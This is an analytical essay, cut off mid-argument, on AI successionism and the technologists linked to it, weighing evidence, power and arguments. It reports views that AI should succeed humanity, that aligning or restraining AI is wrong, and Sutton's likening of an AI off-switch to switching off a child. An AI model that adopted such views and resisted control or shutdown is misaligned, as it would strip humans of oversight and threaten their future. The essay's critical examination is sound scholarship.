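# AI successionism among technologists and what it means for sharing AI's gains

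## What is AI successionism?

AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, good or even a duty for artificial intelligence to replace humanity as the leading form of life. The name is recent, but roboticists proposed versions of the idea in the 1980s. People who hold it today include AI researchers, company founders and investors. Some also say that preferring humans to equally capable machines is speciesism, the prejudice of giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species.

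"Leading form of life" means, roughly, the one that decides what happens to the Earth and everything beyond it. A successionist need not want anyone to die or bear any ill will towards the people now alive. Journalists tend to define the view more starkly. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), which reports from a symposium in New York, describes successionists as people who see AI as "our rightful heir". By that description, they think it wrong to suppress AI or even to align it (fit its goals to human values), and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct as a result. Plenty of people hold one of these views without the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

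### A forecast, a permission and a duty

Suppose three friends have read the same news about AI. Nadia says that within fifty years machines will run the economy, do the science and make the big decisions, and that humans will have about as much influence as horses have now. She is making a forecast, which may well be wrong, and time will show whether it is. But we can't tell from it whether she welcomes or dreads that future, just as we can't conclude that a doctor who gives a patient six months to live approves of the death.

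Piotr believes her and is untroubled. He says that if the machines turn out to have moral status, meaning that they matter for their own sake as people do, it would be fine for them to take over. He and Nadia could agree on every date and statistic and still disagree about this, because no measurement will show whether an outcome is fine. But Piotr is only saying that a takeover would be permissible. He isn't asking anyone to do anything, and he would be just as content if humans stayed in charge.

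Ruth says that people have a duty to build such machines and then step aside, which implies that those who hold the machines back are doing wrong. Since a duty to do something implies that it is permissible, Ruth must also accept Piotr's view, but he need not accept hers. Neither of them has to accept Nadia's. Ruth, for example, could think that humanity will probably fail to build a successor, and push harder for one because of that.

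Only Piotr and Ruth are successionists, because only they have judged the outcome. Getting from Nadia's forecast to either of their positions requires a premise about what matters, such as that a world of flourishing machines is as good as one of flourishing people.

People have made all three kinds of claim. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories and expects an AI to rule over a permanently disempowered humanity. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, adding that he feared something worse, that everyone might die. This is a forecast, and it would be a mistake to call him a successionist. A researcher from another big AI company, who sat beside the Vox reporter after the symposium, gave a permission when he or she said it would be okay if humans did not survive at all. Daniel Faggella, the market researcher who organised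 the symposium, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and valuable that one would prefer it, not humanity, to decide the future of life. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarises Faggella's position as a moral duty to create a superior species and then make way for it.

Many speakers mix the three, usually by arguing that succession is inevitable. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, has called succession to AI inevitable and said that "we should not resist". It is reasonable to think that nobody can have a duty to prevent what nobody can prevent, but an unavoidable event can still be bad, and people may still have a great deal of say over when it comes, what form it takes and how the living fare in it.

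Jan Kulveit, a critic who considers successionist ideologies false and dangerous, describes a different shift between claims in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). A speaker defends the modest claim that "some form of succession in future may happen and even be desirable", and the listener comes away with the much stronger claim that any succession nobody prevents will be good. Kulveit's essay is mainly about why such ideas spread, and one commenter complained that it analyses opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between the two claims. Piotr's permission was conditional on the machines mattering morally, and a great many possible AIs would not meet that condition.

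### Neighbouring views

Plain optimism about AI is the easiest view to distinguish from successionism. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the same symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". An optimist like Carson may expect as much from the technology as Faggella does, but still wants it to serve people.

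Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to enhance themselves, possibly beyond recognition. About twenty scientists and writers issued a Transhumanist Declaration in 1998. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* recounts that they wanted to overcome ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to planet Earth, and to give individuals a wide choice over how to do so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pictured an enhanced person celebrating a 170th birthday and feeling stronger than ever. Transhumanism is far from successionism in this respect, because that person, however strange, is still the one who was born 170 years earlier.

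Posthumanism, as used here, holds that humanity should give rise to minds that move beyond it altogether. (Humanities scholars use the word differently. Bakewell, in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be "Human"*, treats it as the opposite of transhumanism, because posthumanism would eliminate human consciousness and transhumanism would spread it through everything.) The same person often holds both posthumanist and successionist views, but the posthumanist's new minds might be heavily re-engineered humans, whereas the successionist's are AIs.

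Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of all these views, thinks this last difference matters less than it seems. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes AIs that engineers build from scratch, which would displace humans "like an invasive species let loose on an island", from posthumans, who are transformed versions of existing people. Torres argues that both routes end with the human species disappearing. Some people say they want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary humans, which Torres calls the "coexistence view", in contrast to the "replacement view". Torres finds coexistence implausible because ordinary humans would keep using resources that the posthumans could put to other purposes.

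That is a serious prediction about how posthumans would behave, but it isn't evidence of what advocates of coexistence want. Torres has drawn criticism before for similar conflation. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping beliefs common in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan grants that the label identifies real shared assumptions, but compares this to a medieval peasant noticing how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them.

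Successionism differs from both antihumanism and "AI handoverism". Antihumanists hold that humans are so destructive that they deserve to exist less than animals, plants or even rocks do, and some would not mourn an empty planet. The American Scholar groups them with transhumanists because both expect *Homo sapiens* to disappear, but the astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *The penalty of Adams* (2026), calls the symmetry false. Successionists usually want more mind in the universe, so they have little in common with people who would accept a planet without any. "AI handoverism", a term that came into use in the autumn of 2026, is defined by Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, as the belief that humanity should hand ultimate control over its future to an all-powerful AI. A handoverist may want this because they believe a benevolent AI would look after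 people better than people do, not because they want AI to replace them.

### Moravec, Minsky and de Garis

The first books on the subject already blurred the line between becoming machines and giving way to them. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his argument in *Mind Children* (1988) on evolution. Living things once passed on almost everything through their genes. Humans also pass on culture, which they store in brains, libraries and increasingly in computers, and which has changed faster and faster since the invention of printing. Culture still needs human bodies to carry it, but it won't once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, and then "our DNA will find itself out of a job". Moravec foresaw a "postbiological" world in which humanity had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In the preface to a later book, Moravec (1998) recalled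 that *Mind Children* had predicted humanlike performance on ten-thousand-dollar personal computers in forty years, or around 2028.

On its own, this is the kind of claim Nadia makes. The words "progeny" and "mind children" add approval, since parents generally hope that their children will outlive and outdo them. Moravec was more open about his approval in a 1989 article, quoted by Truthdig, in which he described himself as a writer who "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has less than a hundred years left and then offers ideas for speeding its departure. Brad Leithauser summed up the attitude in the title of his review of the book, *No Loyalty to DNA*. Decades later, the founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement begun in 2022 that wants AI development to go as fast as possible, wrote that it had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

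Yet Moravec also wanted people to survive in machine form, and it troubled him that so much of a mind dies with its body. "We can change ourselves," he told *Wired* in 1995, in a passage archived by Elon University, adding that people could also build "robot children". The abstract of his 1994 talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, describes the same event in two ways, saying that humanity will have "produced a worthy successor" or will have transformed itself, "depending on your point of view". Faggella later made the phrase "worthy successor" into a slogan.

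Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reached the same conclusion by starting from medicine. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) begins with worn-out hearts and joints, which surgeons already replace, and moves on to the brain. Minsky notes that a brain transplant would not work, because the patient would lose the knowledge and processes that make up his or her identity. But a copy would only need to reproduce enough of each part's function to have the right effects on the other parts. A brain has trillions of connections, and a million machines that each made a thousand parts a second could produce a trillion parts in about seventeen minutes. People now call this mind uploading, which means re-creating a particular person's mind in a machine. The result would be a digital mind, one that runs on computers and may have experiences and interests of its own. Minsky answers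 the question in his title with "Yes, but they will be our children." He saw that people who repaired themselves this way would be turning themselves into machines, and he denied that it made much sense to speak of "us" and "them".

By Minsky's standard, a person is knowledge and processes, so an upload that keeps all of them is a survivor, but the standard doesn't settle whether one that keeps half is. The AI company researcher who told Vox that human extinction would be okay reasoned that AIs learn from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. He was applying Minsky's standard with most of the knowledge and processes gone. Because there is no agreed threshold for how much has to carry over, a person can move from supporting life extension to accepting replacement without crossing a clear line. Some transhumanists make this shift easier by counting posthuman descendants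 as part of "humanity", as Truthdig points out, so a promise to prevent human extinction need not be a promise to preserve *Homo sapiens*.

A more practical test is to ask what happens to a living person who wants to continue existing. Uploading, if it works, gives that person a future, while an independent AI that takes over may or may not. Merging with machines doesn't guarantee one either. A biologist at the same gathering who was enthusiastic about merging said that only a select group of people would make it through.

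Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who tried to build artificial brains, thought people would go to war over godlike machines. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he called these machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and divided humanity into Cosmists, who would build them, and Terrans, who would stop the Cosmists by force if necessary. He also described Cyborgists, who hope to avoid the conflict by becoming artilects themselves. He expected the war late in this century, with billions of dead, and leaned towards the Cosmists with open misgivings. The war is speculation, but in his account both camps believe such machines are possible and would far surpass people, and they disagree about whether to build them.

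### The cheap-sharing argument

Minsky thought that in this future "attaining wealth will not be a problem". He imagined a machine that could copy itself in a week. Thirty weeks of doubling would produce a billion machines that could power themselves and build whatever people asked for. He worried about keeping such machines in check but said little about who would own them.

According to the cheap-sharing argument, it would not matter much if a few people ended up owning almost everything, because they would need to be only slightly generous, not fair or even especially kind, for everyone to be well off. If AI does nearly all the work and also builds more of itself, total output could grow to many times what it is today, and a tiny fraction of it would be enough to share. Suppose output grows a thousandfold and the people in control keep 99.9 per cent of it. The remaining thousandth would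 equal today's entire world economy, and the rest of humanity could live on it without working.

A controller is a person or small group with decisive say over very powerful AI and the wealth it produces, such as a company founder, a board or a head of government. "Decisive" means that no court, tax office or electorate can force a different division of that wealth. Where such bodies still have power, what people receive depends on them, and the private convictions of the rich matter less. Workers have some power today because employers need them, but they may lose it. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, describes an interview in which Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at the AI company Anthropic, predicted that nearly everyone will become permanently unemployable and rely on government welfare. Lin thought people should be angry about it, and remarked, "I won't meet those people."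 The prediction is not successionist, but if it came true, most people could no longer withhold their work and would have to count on somebody's willingness to provide for them.

When a controller is in charge, the willingness to share is the controller's. Ordinary people get total output multiplied by the share the controller gives away, so if that share is zero, they get nothing, however large the output. The argument therefore works only if the controller has at least a little goodwill towards ordinary humans in particular.

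Successionism does not rule that out. A controller could hope for machine successors and still want every living person to be comfortable. Some versions of the view, however, give a reason against sharing. The philosopher Derek Shiller, also quoted by Truthdig, has argued that humanity should engineer its own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives. A controller who accepted this need not hate anyone, but would see whatever went to humans as taken from beings who could make better use of it. Whether such a controller would still share, if sharing took only a tiny part of those resources, depends on how much they still cared about living people.

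## Who has said that AI should succeed humanity, and what power do they have?

The argument that sharing AI's gains would be cheap depends on what whoever controls AI cares about, so it matters whether the people who want AI to succeed humanity are close to controlling it. Most are not, and the clearest statements come from a professor, a start-up founder, a market researcher and a magazine essayist, none of whom runs a leading AI company. Among people with real power over such a company, only Larry Page and Elon Musk could seriously be counted as wanting AI to succeed humanity. The evidence about both is poor, because Page's statements are known only from other people's accounts and Musk's conflict with each other.

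Power here means the ability to decide what a leading AI company does with its systems and its income. Nobody yet has as much power as a controller would, since courts, tax offices and shareholders can still overrule everyone named below. The strongest evidence of a person's view is their own writing or a recording of them. A witness's memory of a conversation is weaker evidence, particularly if the witness gains from the story. An anonymous remark shows that somebody holds the view, but not whether that person has any power.

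### Larry Page

Everything known about the views of Page, a co-founder of Google, comes from other people. The fullest account is in *Life 3.0* (2017) by the physicist Max Tegmark, who was a guest at Musk's party in Napa Valley in July 2015, where Page and Musk argued. According to Tegmark, Page held that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step in the cosmic evolution" and that the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking how Page could be so confident that such minds wouldn't destroy everything people care about, and Page at times called him "speciesist". Page worried that fear of AI would delay the digital utopia.

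The word "desirable" makes Page's statement a judgement as well as a forecast. In this telling, he did not say that anyone had a duty to step aside. He also did not wish people harm. He expected things to go well and was far more confident of this than Musk was.

Elon Musk testified about his dispute with Google co-founder Larry Page on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015 and left in 2018. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his testimony that Page predicted utopia at a meeting in 2015 and insulted him when he raised the risks. The insult was "speciesist", and Musk testified that OpenAI owes its existence to it. *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman*, from Courthouse News, reports that he remembered thinking "This is nuts," and describes him as liveliest on this subject and monotone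 for most of the day.

The accounts agree on the insult but not on the year. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes a very similar quarrel at one of Musk's birthday parties in Napa Valley, but in 2013. Either the two men had this argument more than once or one of the dates is wrong. Isaacson also seems to be the source of the harshest phrase. Garrison Lovely writes in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* that Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". In the biography, those words appear outside quotation marks, as Isaacson's summary of Page's view, so Page may never have said them.

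Musk had a stake in his testimony. He was seeking more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, he owned a rival AI company, and the story makes his part in founding OpenAI look like a rescue. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, spent hours challenging his motives. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, Savitt implied that Musk's fears grew whenever someone else was in charge. He also asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said that Musk's 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety.

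There is less reason to doubt the story about Page. Tegmark published it nine years before the trial, long before Musk had an AI company to promote, and he writes about Page with affection. Tegmark isn't neutral, since Musk gave $10 million to his Future of Life Institute in 2015. Still, Page very likely said roughly this at a party more than a decade ago. It is unclear whether he would say it today. He did not respond when The Wall Street Journal asked him for comment for an essay in October 2025.

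Page stepped down as chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2019 but stayed on the board. He and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, own most of a class of shares that carry ten votes each. According to Alphabet's filings in recent years, the two hold a little over half of all votes, and Page holds about a quarter. Page could not replace Alphabet's directors alone, but he and Brin could do so together, and Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI laboratories.

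### Richard Sutton

Sutton has said far more than Page in public, and over a longer period. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In a 2015 talk that Lovely quotes, he asked his audience to suppose that everything fails and AI kills us all. He then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". His 2023 talk on AI succession included the line about not resisting and a warning that AI "could displace us from existence".

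The best source for Richard Sutton's view is *Richard Sutton*, a long conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published with a transcript in September 2025. Sutton said that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" was inevitable. A future run by augmented humans would be transhumanist rather than successionist, so his prediction is not purely successionist. He placed the change among four great stages of the universe, after dust became stars, stars made planets and planets gave rise to life, and said "we should be proud" of it.

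But Sutton allowed that people may reasonably feel otherwise. He said it is "our choice" whether to see AIs as offspring to celebrate or as strangers to be horrified by, although he admitted that it hardly feels like a choice. He also accepted that some possible outcomes are bad. When Patel suggested giving AIs good values, as parents do with children, Sutton added that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

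If Sutton means that, it is a large concession, because a great many people would refuse, and a succession that waited for their consent might never come. He didn't say how the condition fits with a process he regards as inevitable. He seemed less troubled by a loss of human control than Patel was, partly because he thinks most people have little control to lose. He pointed out that most of humanity has no influence over who holds the atom bombs. He called the current state of the world "pretty bad" and warned against "the feeling of entitlement" that comes from having been here first.

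A month later, Sutton appeared in David A. Price's Wall Street Journal essay. Price was used to sorting AI researchers into optimists, who think aligning AI with human interests is no problem, and doomers, who want a pause. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* recounts that he found a third group, who asked "what's the big deal, anyway?", and named them the "cheerful apocalyptics". Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing.

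Sutton predicts that AI will succeed humanity, considers this acceptable, and gives it considerable encouragement. The sources for his views are excellent. However, he has little power. He is a professor at the University of Alberta and once worked for DeepMind, and the methods he invented now help to train most leading models, but he doesn't decide how anyone uses them. He even thinks that large language models, on which the leading companies have staked their money, are a dead end.

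### Guillaume Verdon

Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, began effective accelerationism under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. In July 2022, he and a co-author known as bayeslord posted *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the movement's founding text and the source of the remark about having no particular allegiance to biology. They describe part of the movement, including Beff, as post-humanist. They argue that consciousness will have to move from biological bodies into something else to reach the stars, and that working directly on that move is among the best ways to help civilisation grow.

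He wrote that text himself, though under a pseudonym and in the style of an internet manifesto. He recommends a course of action rather than merely permitting one, but he doesn't recommend getting rid of anybody. Moving consciousness into machines could mean uploading the people who want it, and he doesn't say what would become of everyone else. Many of those who later put "e/acc" in their social media profiles seem to have meant little more by it than opposition to AI regulation, so it would be a mistake to assume they all believe what the founding text says.

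*Forbes* revealed Verdon's identity in December 2023. He runs Extropic, a start-up that designs unconventional computer chips. Extropic doesn't build leading AI models, and any influence he has on the companies that do comes from the popularity of his ideas among their founders and investors.

### Daniel Faggella and the two symposia

Faggella goes furthest, since he speaks of a duty, and he has done more than anyone else to organise people around the view. In June 2025 he held a symposium on the "posthuman transition" in a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Guests spent the afternoon discussing futures in which humanity hands its power, or its whole existence, to a superhuman intelligence, according to Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, which summarises the account of a *Wired* reporter who attended. Faggella wrote on LinkedIn that the guests included founders of AI companies worth between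 $100 million and $5 billion, and most of the important philosophers of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do whatever a human mind can).

The New York symposium followed in September 2025, and Vox published its report in May 2026.

The gatherings are limited evidence of what people at the large laboratories believe. Some of their staff were evidently curious enough to come, but people attend symposia to listen, to argue or to meet investors, and the description of the San Francisco guest list comes from the host himself. The AI company researcher's remark to the reporter in New York that human extinction would be okay is better evidence, but the researcher is anonymous and could be a director or a new recruit. Teslo also reports overhearing people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place, though she adds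 that the position doesn't seem popular or common.

Faggella explained the shortage of names to *Wired* by saying that the big laboratories, "the people that know that AGI is likely to end humanity", keep quiet because "the incentives don't permit it". He may be right that saying such a thing would do a chief executive serious harm. But executives who disagreed with him would be just as silent, so their silence isn't evidence that they agree with him.

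He runs a market research firm and a series of interviews and events. He can bring people together, which gives him influence but no say over a laboratory's models or money.

The essayist Ginevra Davis has even less power and writes with more conviction. In *The Silicon Man*, published in Arena Magazine in March 2026, she suggests that the purpose of humans might be to make their successors. Teslo, who considers the essay the best account of the impulse, quotes its line "man evolved to mine the silicon" and its description of humans as an intermediary step, "a bootloader, if you will". A bootloader is the small program that runs when a computer starts, loads the main operating system and hands over control. Davis took the comparison from Elon Musk, whose tweet opens her essay.

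### Elon Musk

On 3 August 2014 Musk wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," and added that this looked increasingly probable. For years afterwards he was the best-known opponent of the view he attributed to Page. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) reproduces the post, which had been seen 5.6 million times by then, and some of the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball, of OpenAI, took Musk to be saying that we are building a successor species, and noted that Musk had also suggested that AI models might have moral status.

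They may have read him correctly, but Musk's sentence only describes what would count as success for a bootloader. He did not say that humans are only a bootloader, or that they should disappear once the job is done. The metaphor doesn't require that either, since a real bootloader stays on the disk after the system is running. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) says the post recasts his old warning and notes that he continued to stress the dangers of AI.

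Musk's other statements from 2026 don't settle the matter. At Davos in January, he presented his companies as the way to save humanity, which he thinks may be the only intelligent life in the universe (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a long podcast interview with Musk. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, he wrote that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survive and would be content so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. This is a critic's interpretation, not Musk's own words. In April, Musk testified to the jury that AI could kill everyone and that "we don't want to have a 'Terminator' outcome".

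Two weeks after the bootloader post, Musk spoke to Isaacson, his biographer, for a new podcast. The Chinese site Huxiu published an edited translation, *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), which is good enough for the gist but not for his exact words. Musk said that keeping humans in charge of minds far beyond their own isn't feasible as engineering. He expected a superintelligence to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance and not bothering to rule them. He wanted to build in a love of truth and a curiosity about the universe, so that the AI would find human civilisation worth keeping. He was predicting that humans will not stay in control and hoping that they survive, and someone who regretted that prospect could say the same things.

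These statements would be consistent if Musk wants intelligence to last and spread, and would like humans to be part of that. If so, it matters how much he would give up to keep humans included, which he has not said.

Musk comes closer to being a controller than anyone else with successionist statements on record. SpaceX, which he runs, has bought xAI, the AI company he founded. *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on ‘Super Intelligence’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that when a user on X asked in October whether he would rename the business to match President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", Musk replied, "Yes, we will make that change." A name is a minor matter, but few chief executives could change one in a reply to a stranger. The exchange also shows a limit to his power, since he was adopting a term that a president had chosen. Mowshowitz reports that xAI's former safety team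 has left, and that Musk dismissed such teams as powerless and there only to reassure outsiders.

### Sam Altman and Dario Amodei

Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in his December 2017 blog post *The Merge* that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". He thought humanity could either be the biological bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it successfully. He presented merging as the way to avoid fading away, so the line about descendants sounds like Moravec only when it is read out of context.

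Even Torres, who rarely gives technologists the benefit of the doubt, writes that Altman "doesn't appear to be an AI successionist". Torres notes that Altman thinks people will have to merge with machines to survive, and that he has signed up with a company that offers to preserve brains so that someone can digitise them later. Both facts suggest that Altman hopes to be part of the future himself, rather than leave it to AI.

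The latest dispute is about handing control to AI (handoverism), not about AI succeeding humanity. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November 2026 that AI leaders disagreed over whether people should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to Mills, some people at the AI company Anthropic thought advanced AI could eventually take over decisions from humans. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) adds that Altman and Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

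Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject. Williams does not believe the denial, arguing that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

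Even if Williams is right, that would make Amodei a handoverist, who wants an AI to run things for people's benefit, not a successionist. Torres tries to show that he is a successionist by quoting a passage in which Amodei says that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". But those minds are human, and Amodei adds that they carry risks. Torres also concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the biological species should die out. A published denial is weak evidence of what a chief executive privately believes, because he would lose a lot by admitting to successionism. It is still stronger than the evidence that Amodei is a successionist, since nobody has heard him express that belief.

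Both men run companies that build some of the most capable AI in the world, and both have boards above them. OpenAI's directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, and did so in November 2023, but they took him back within days after nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic gave an independent trust the right to choose most of its directors. Mark Zuckerberg has firmer control of Meta than either man has of his company, because he controls a majority of the votes. Meta's public position, as Wang put it, is against a handover.

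### Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen

Thiel, a billionaire investor, is on many lists of successionists because he hesitated when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him in June 2025 whether he would prefer the human race to endure. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes the exchange. Thiel began with "Uh" and said he didn't know. When Douthat remarked on the long hesitation, Thiel answered that "there's so many questions implicit in this". Douthat then asked more simply whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said "Yes".

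Clips of the hesitation often leave out his answer, which was "Yes". His next remarks partly explain the delay. He said he wants a technology that would let a person "change your heart and change your mind and change your whole body", and added that Christianity asks for something more, a change of the soul. Someone who hopes that people will become immortal and very different has a reason to hesitate over the word "endure", since it isn't obvious whether the human race endures if everybody in it has been transformed. The view he describes here is transhumanist and doesn't involve AI successors. The recording is poor evidence that he holds a darker view.

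Thiel has power over AI as an investor. His venture fund was an early backer of DeepMind, and he co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, where special shares give him and two other founders close to half of the votes. Palantir's software runs on other companies' AI models, and the company doesn't build leading models of its own.

Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and xAI, is linked to successionism by association. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which he published in October 2023, ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes Beff Jezos. It also calls slowing down AI a form of murder, on the grounds that AI could have prevented deaths. But it says that people "will always be the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". Earlier that year, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen had argued that AI has no goals and doesn't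 want anything, because it isn't alive. If he believes that, he has no reason to see AI as a successor. In October 2026, Ball asked Andreessen, among others, whether Musk was right about a successor species, and Andreessen's published views imply that he would have to say no.

### The statements compared

| Person | Claim | Source quality | Power over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | Digital life is the desirable next step (about 2015) | Fair: recollections by Tegmark and by Musk, an interested witness; no statement from Page | High: about a quarter of Alphabet's votes, over half together with Brin |
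| Richard Sutton | Succession is inevitable and people should welcome it, but change should be voluntary (2015–2025) | Very good: talks and a recorded interview | Low: professor with great scientific influence |
| Guillaume Verdon | No special loyalty to biology; speed up the move beyond it (2022) | Very good: own text, under a pseudonym | Low: runs a chip start-up |
| Daniel Faggella | Duty to create a worthy successor and make way for it | Good: reporters at his events, a critic's summary | Low: organises events |
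| Ginevra Davis | Creating successors may be humanity's purpose (2026) | Very good: own text | None |
| Elon Musk | Ambiguous: success for a "biological bootloader", alongside hopes that humans survive (2026) | Very good for the post; fair for the translated interview | High: runs SpaceX, which owns xAI |
| Sam Altman | Not a successionist: people should merge with AI (2017) | Very good: own text | High: runs OpenAI, under a board |
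| Dario Amodei | Denies wanting a handover (2026) | Very good for the denial; critics dispute its sincerity | High: runs Anthropic, under a board |
| Peter Thiel | Humanity should survive, radically transformed (2025) | Very good: recorded interview | Moderate: investor |
| Marc Andreessen | Humans should remain the masters of technology (2023) | Very good: own text | Moderate: investor in several AI companies |

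## What are the arguments for a worthy successor, and do they hold?

People who want AI to succeed humanity give four main arguments. They say that succession is inevitable, that the universe is heading towards it, that AIs would be our children, or that AIs would have more valuable minds and lives than ours. Speakers often mix these together. In his conversation with Patel, Sutton went from inevitability to the history of the universe to offspring in about five minutes.

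The philosopher David Hume complained that authors moved from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Advocates of succession often do the same, so it helps to write out their premises.

### Inevitability

Sutton's argument has four steps and a conclusion:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
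2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.
5. Therefore power will pass to AI, or to people whom AI has augmented.

These are all descriptions or forecasts, and Nadia could accept them all and still dread the result. Patel told Sutton that he agreed with all four steps and the conclusion, but still wanted to steer AI so that the change would be good for humans. He pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that a Russian tired of the tsar would still have had good reason to ask what kind of change it would be.

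The step about disagreement does not prove that superintelligence is inevitable, because people have sometimes agreed to stop doing one particular thing while agreeing about little else. Since 1987 nearly every country has cut its production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Sutton could answer that those chemicals had affordable substitutes, whereas superintelligence would give a huge advantage to whoever built it. He could add that the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly made them on a vast scale. These are good points, and they make a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence look very difficult, but they don't show that it is impossible. A delay of some decades would also be easier to agree on.

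The AI builder whom Teslo met in San Francisco also spoke of superintelligence as something "we cannot stop at this point". No single employee can stop it, but some of the people who call it unstoppable are building it. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit suggests that the forecast appeals to them because AI's dangers are painful to think about, and it is a relief to believe that replacement would be desirable, heroic or inevitable. The forecast could still be correct even if people find it comforting.

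Sutton's premise that intelligence brings power follows fairly naturally from his preferred definition of intelligence, the computer scientist John McCarthy's, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Money, energy and allies help with almost any goal, so a system much better than people at achieving goals should usually end up with more of all three. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher who responded to one of Sutton's talks, agreed with his ecological picture of technology but thought it clashed with equating intelligence with dominance. Clever animals don't rule an ecosystem, and they depend on plants and microbes that have no brains. The cleverest humans don't run the world either. A defender of Sutton can reply that humans differ far less in intelligence from one another than from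 chimpanzees, and that humans now decide how much forest chimpanzees keep.

Even if intelligence brings power, Sutton's steps lead to succession only if AIs also come to pursue goals of their own. A superintelligent system that pursued its owner's goals would gather resources for the owner. The owner would become immensely powerful, but AI would not succeed humanity.

Sutton's jump from forecast to approval is easiest to see in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, where he writes that AI can be viewed as an inevitable step in the development of the universe, "in which case it should be embraced". This needs a premise such as "people should embrace whatever is inevitable", which hardly anyone believes. Death is inevitable, for example, but doctors are still right to postpone it.

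A more modest premise would be that people should try to get the best version of what they can't prevent rather than waste effort fighting it. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery accepts something close to this. She agrees that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor. But she rejects the idea that such an AI would be so much better that people should choose it over human descendants. The argument from inevitability can't support that choice, because it assumes people don't have one.

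### The direction of the universe

Verdon and his co-author bayeslord begin *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with physics. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter that receives a steady flow of energy tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more energy and preserve itself.
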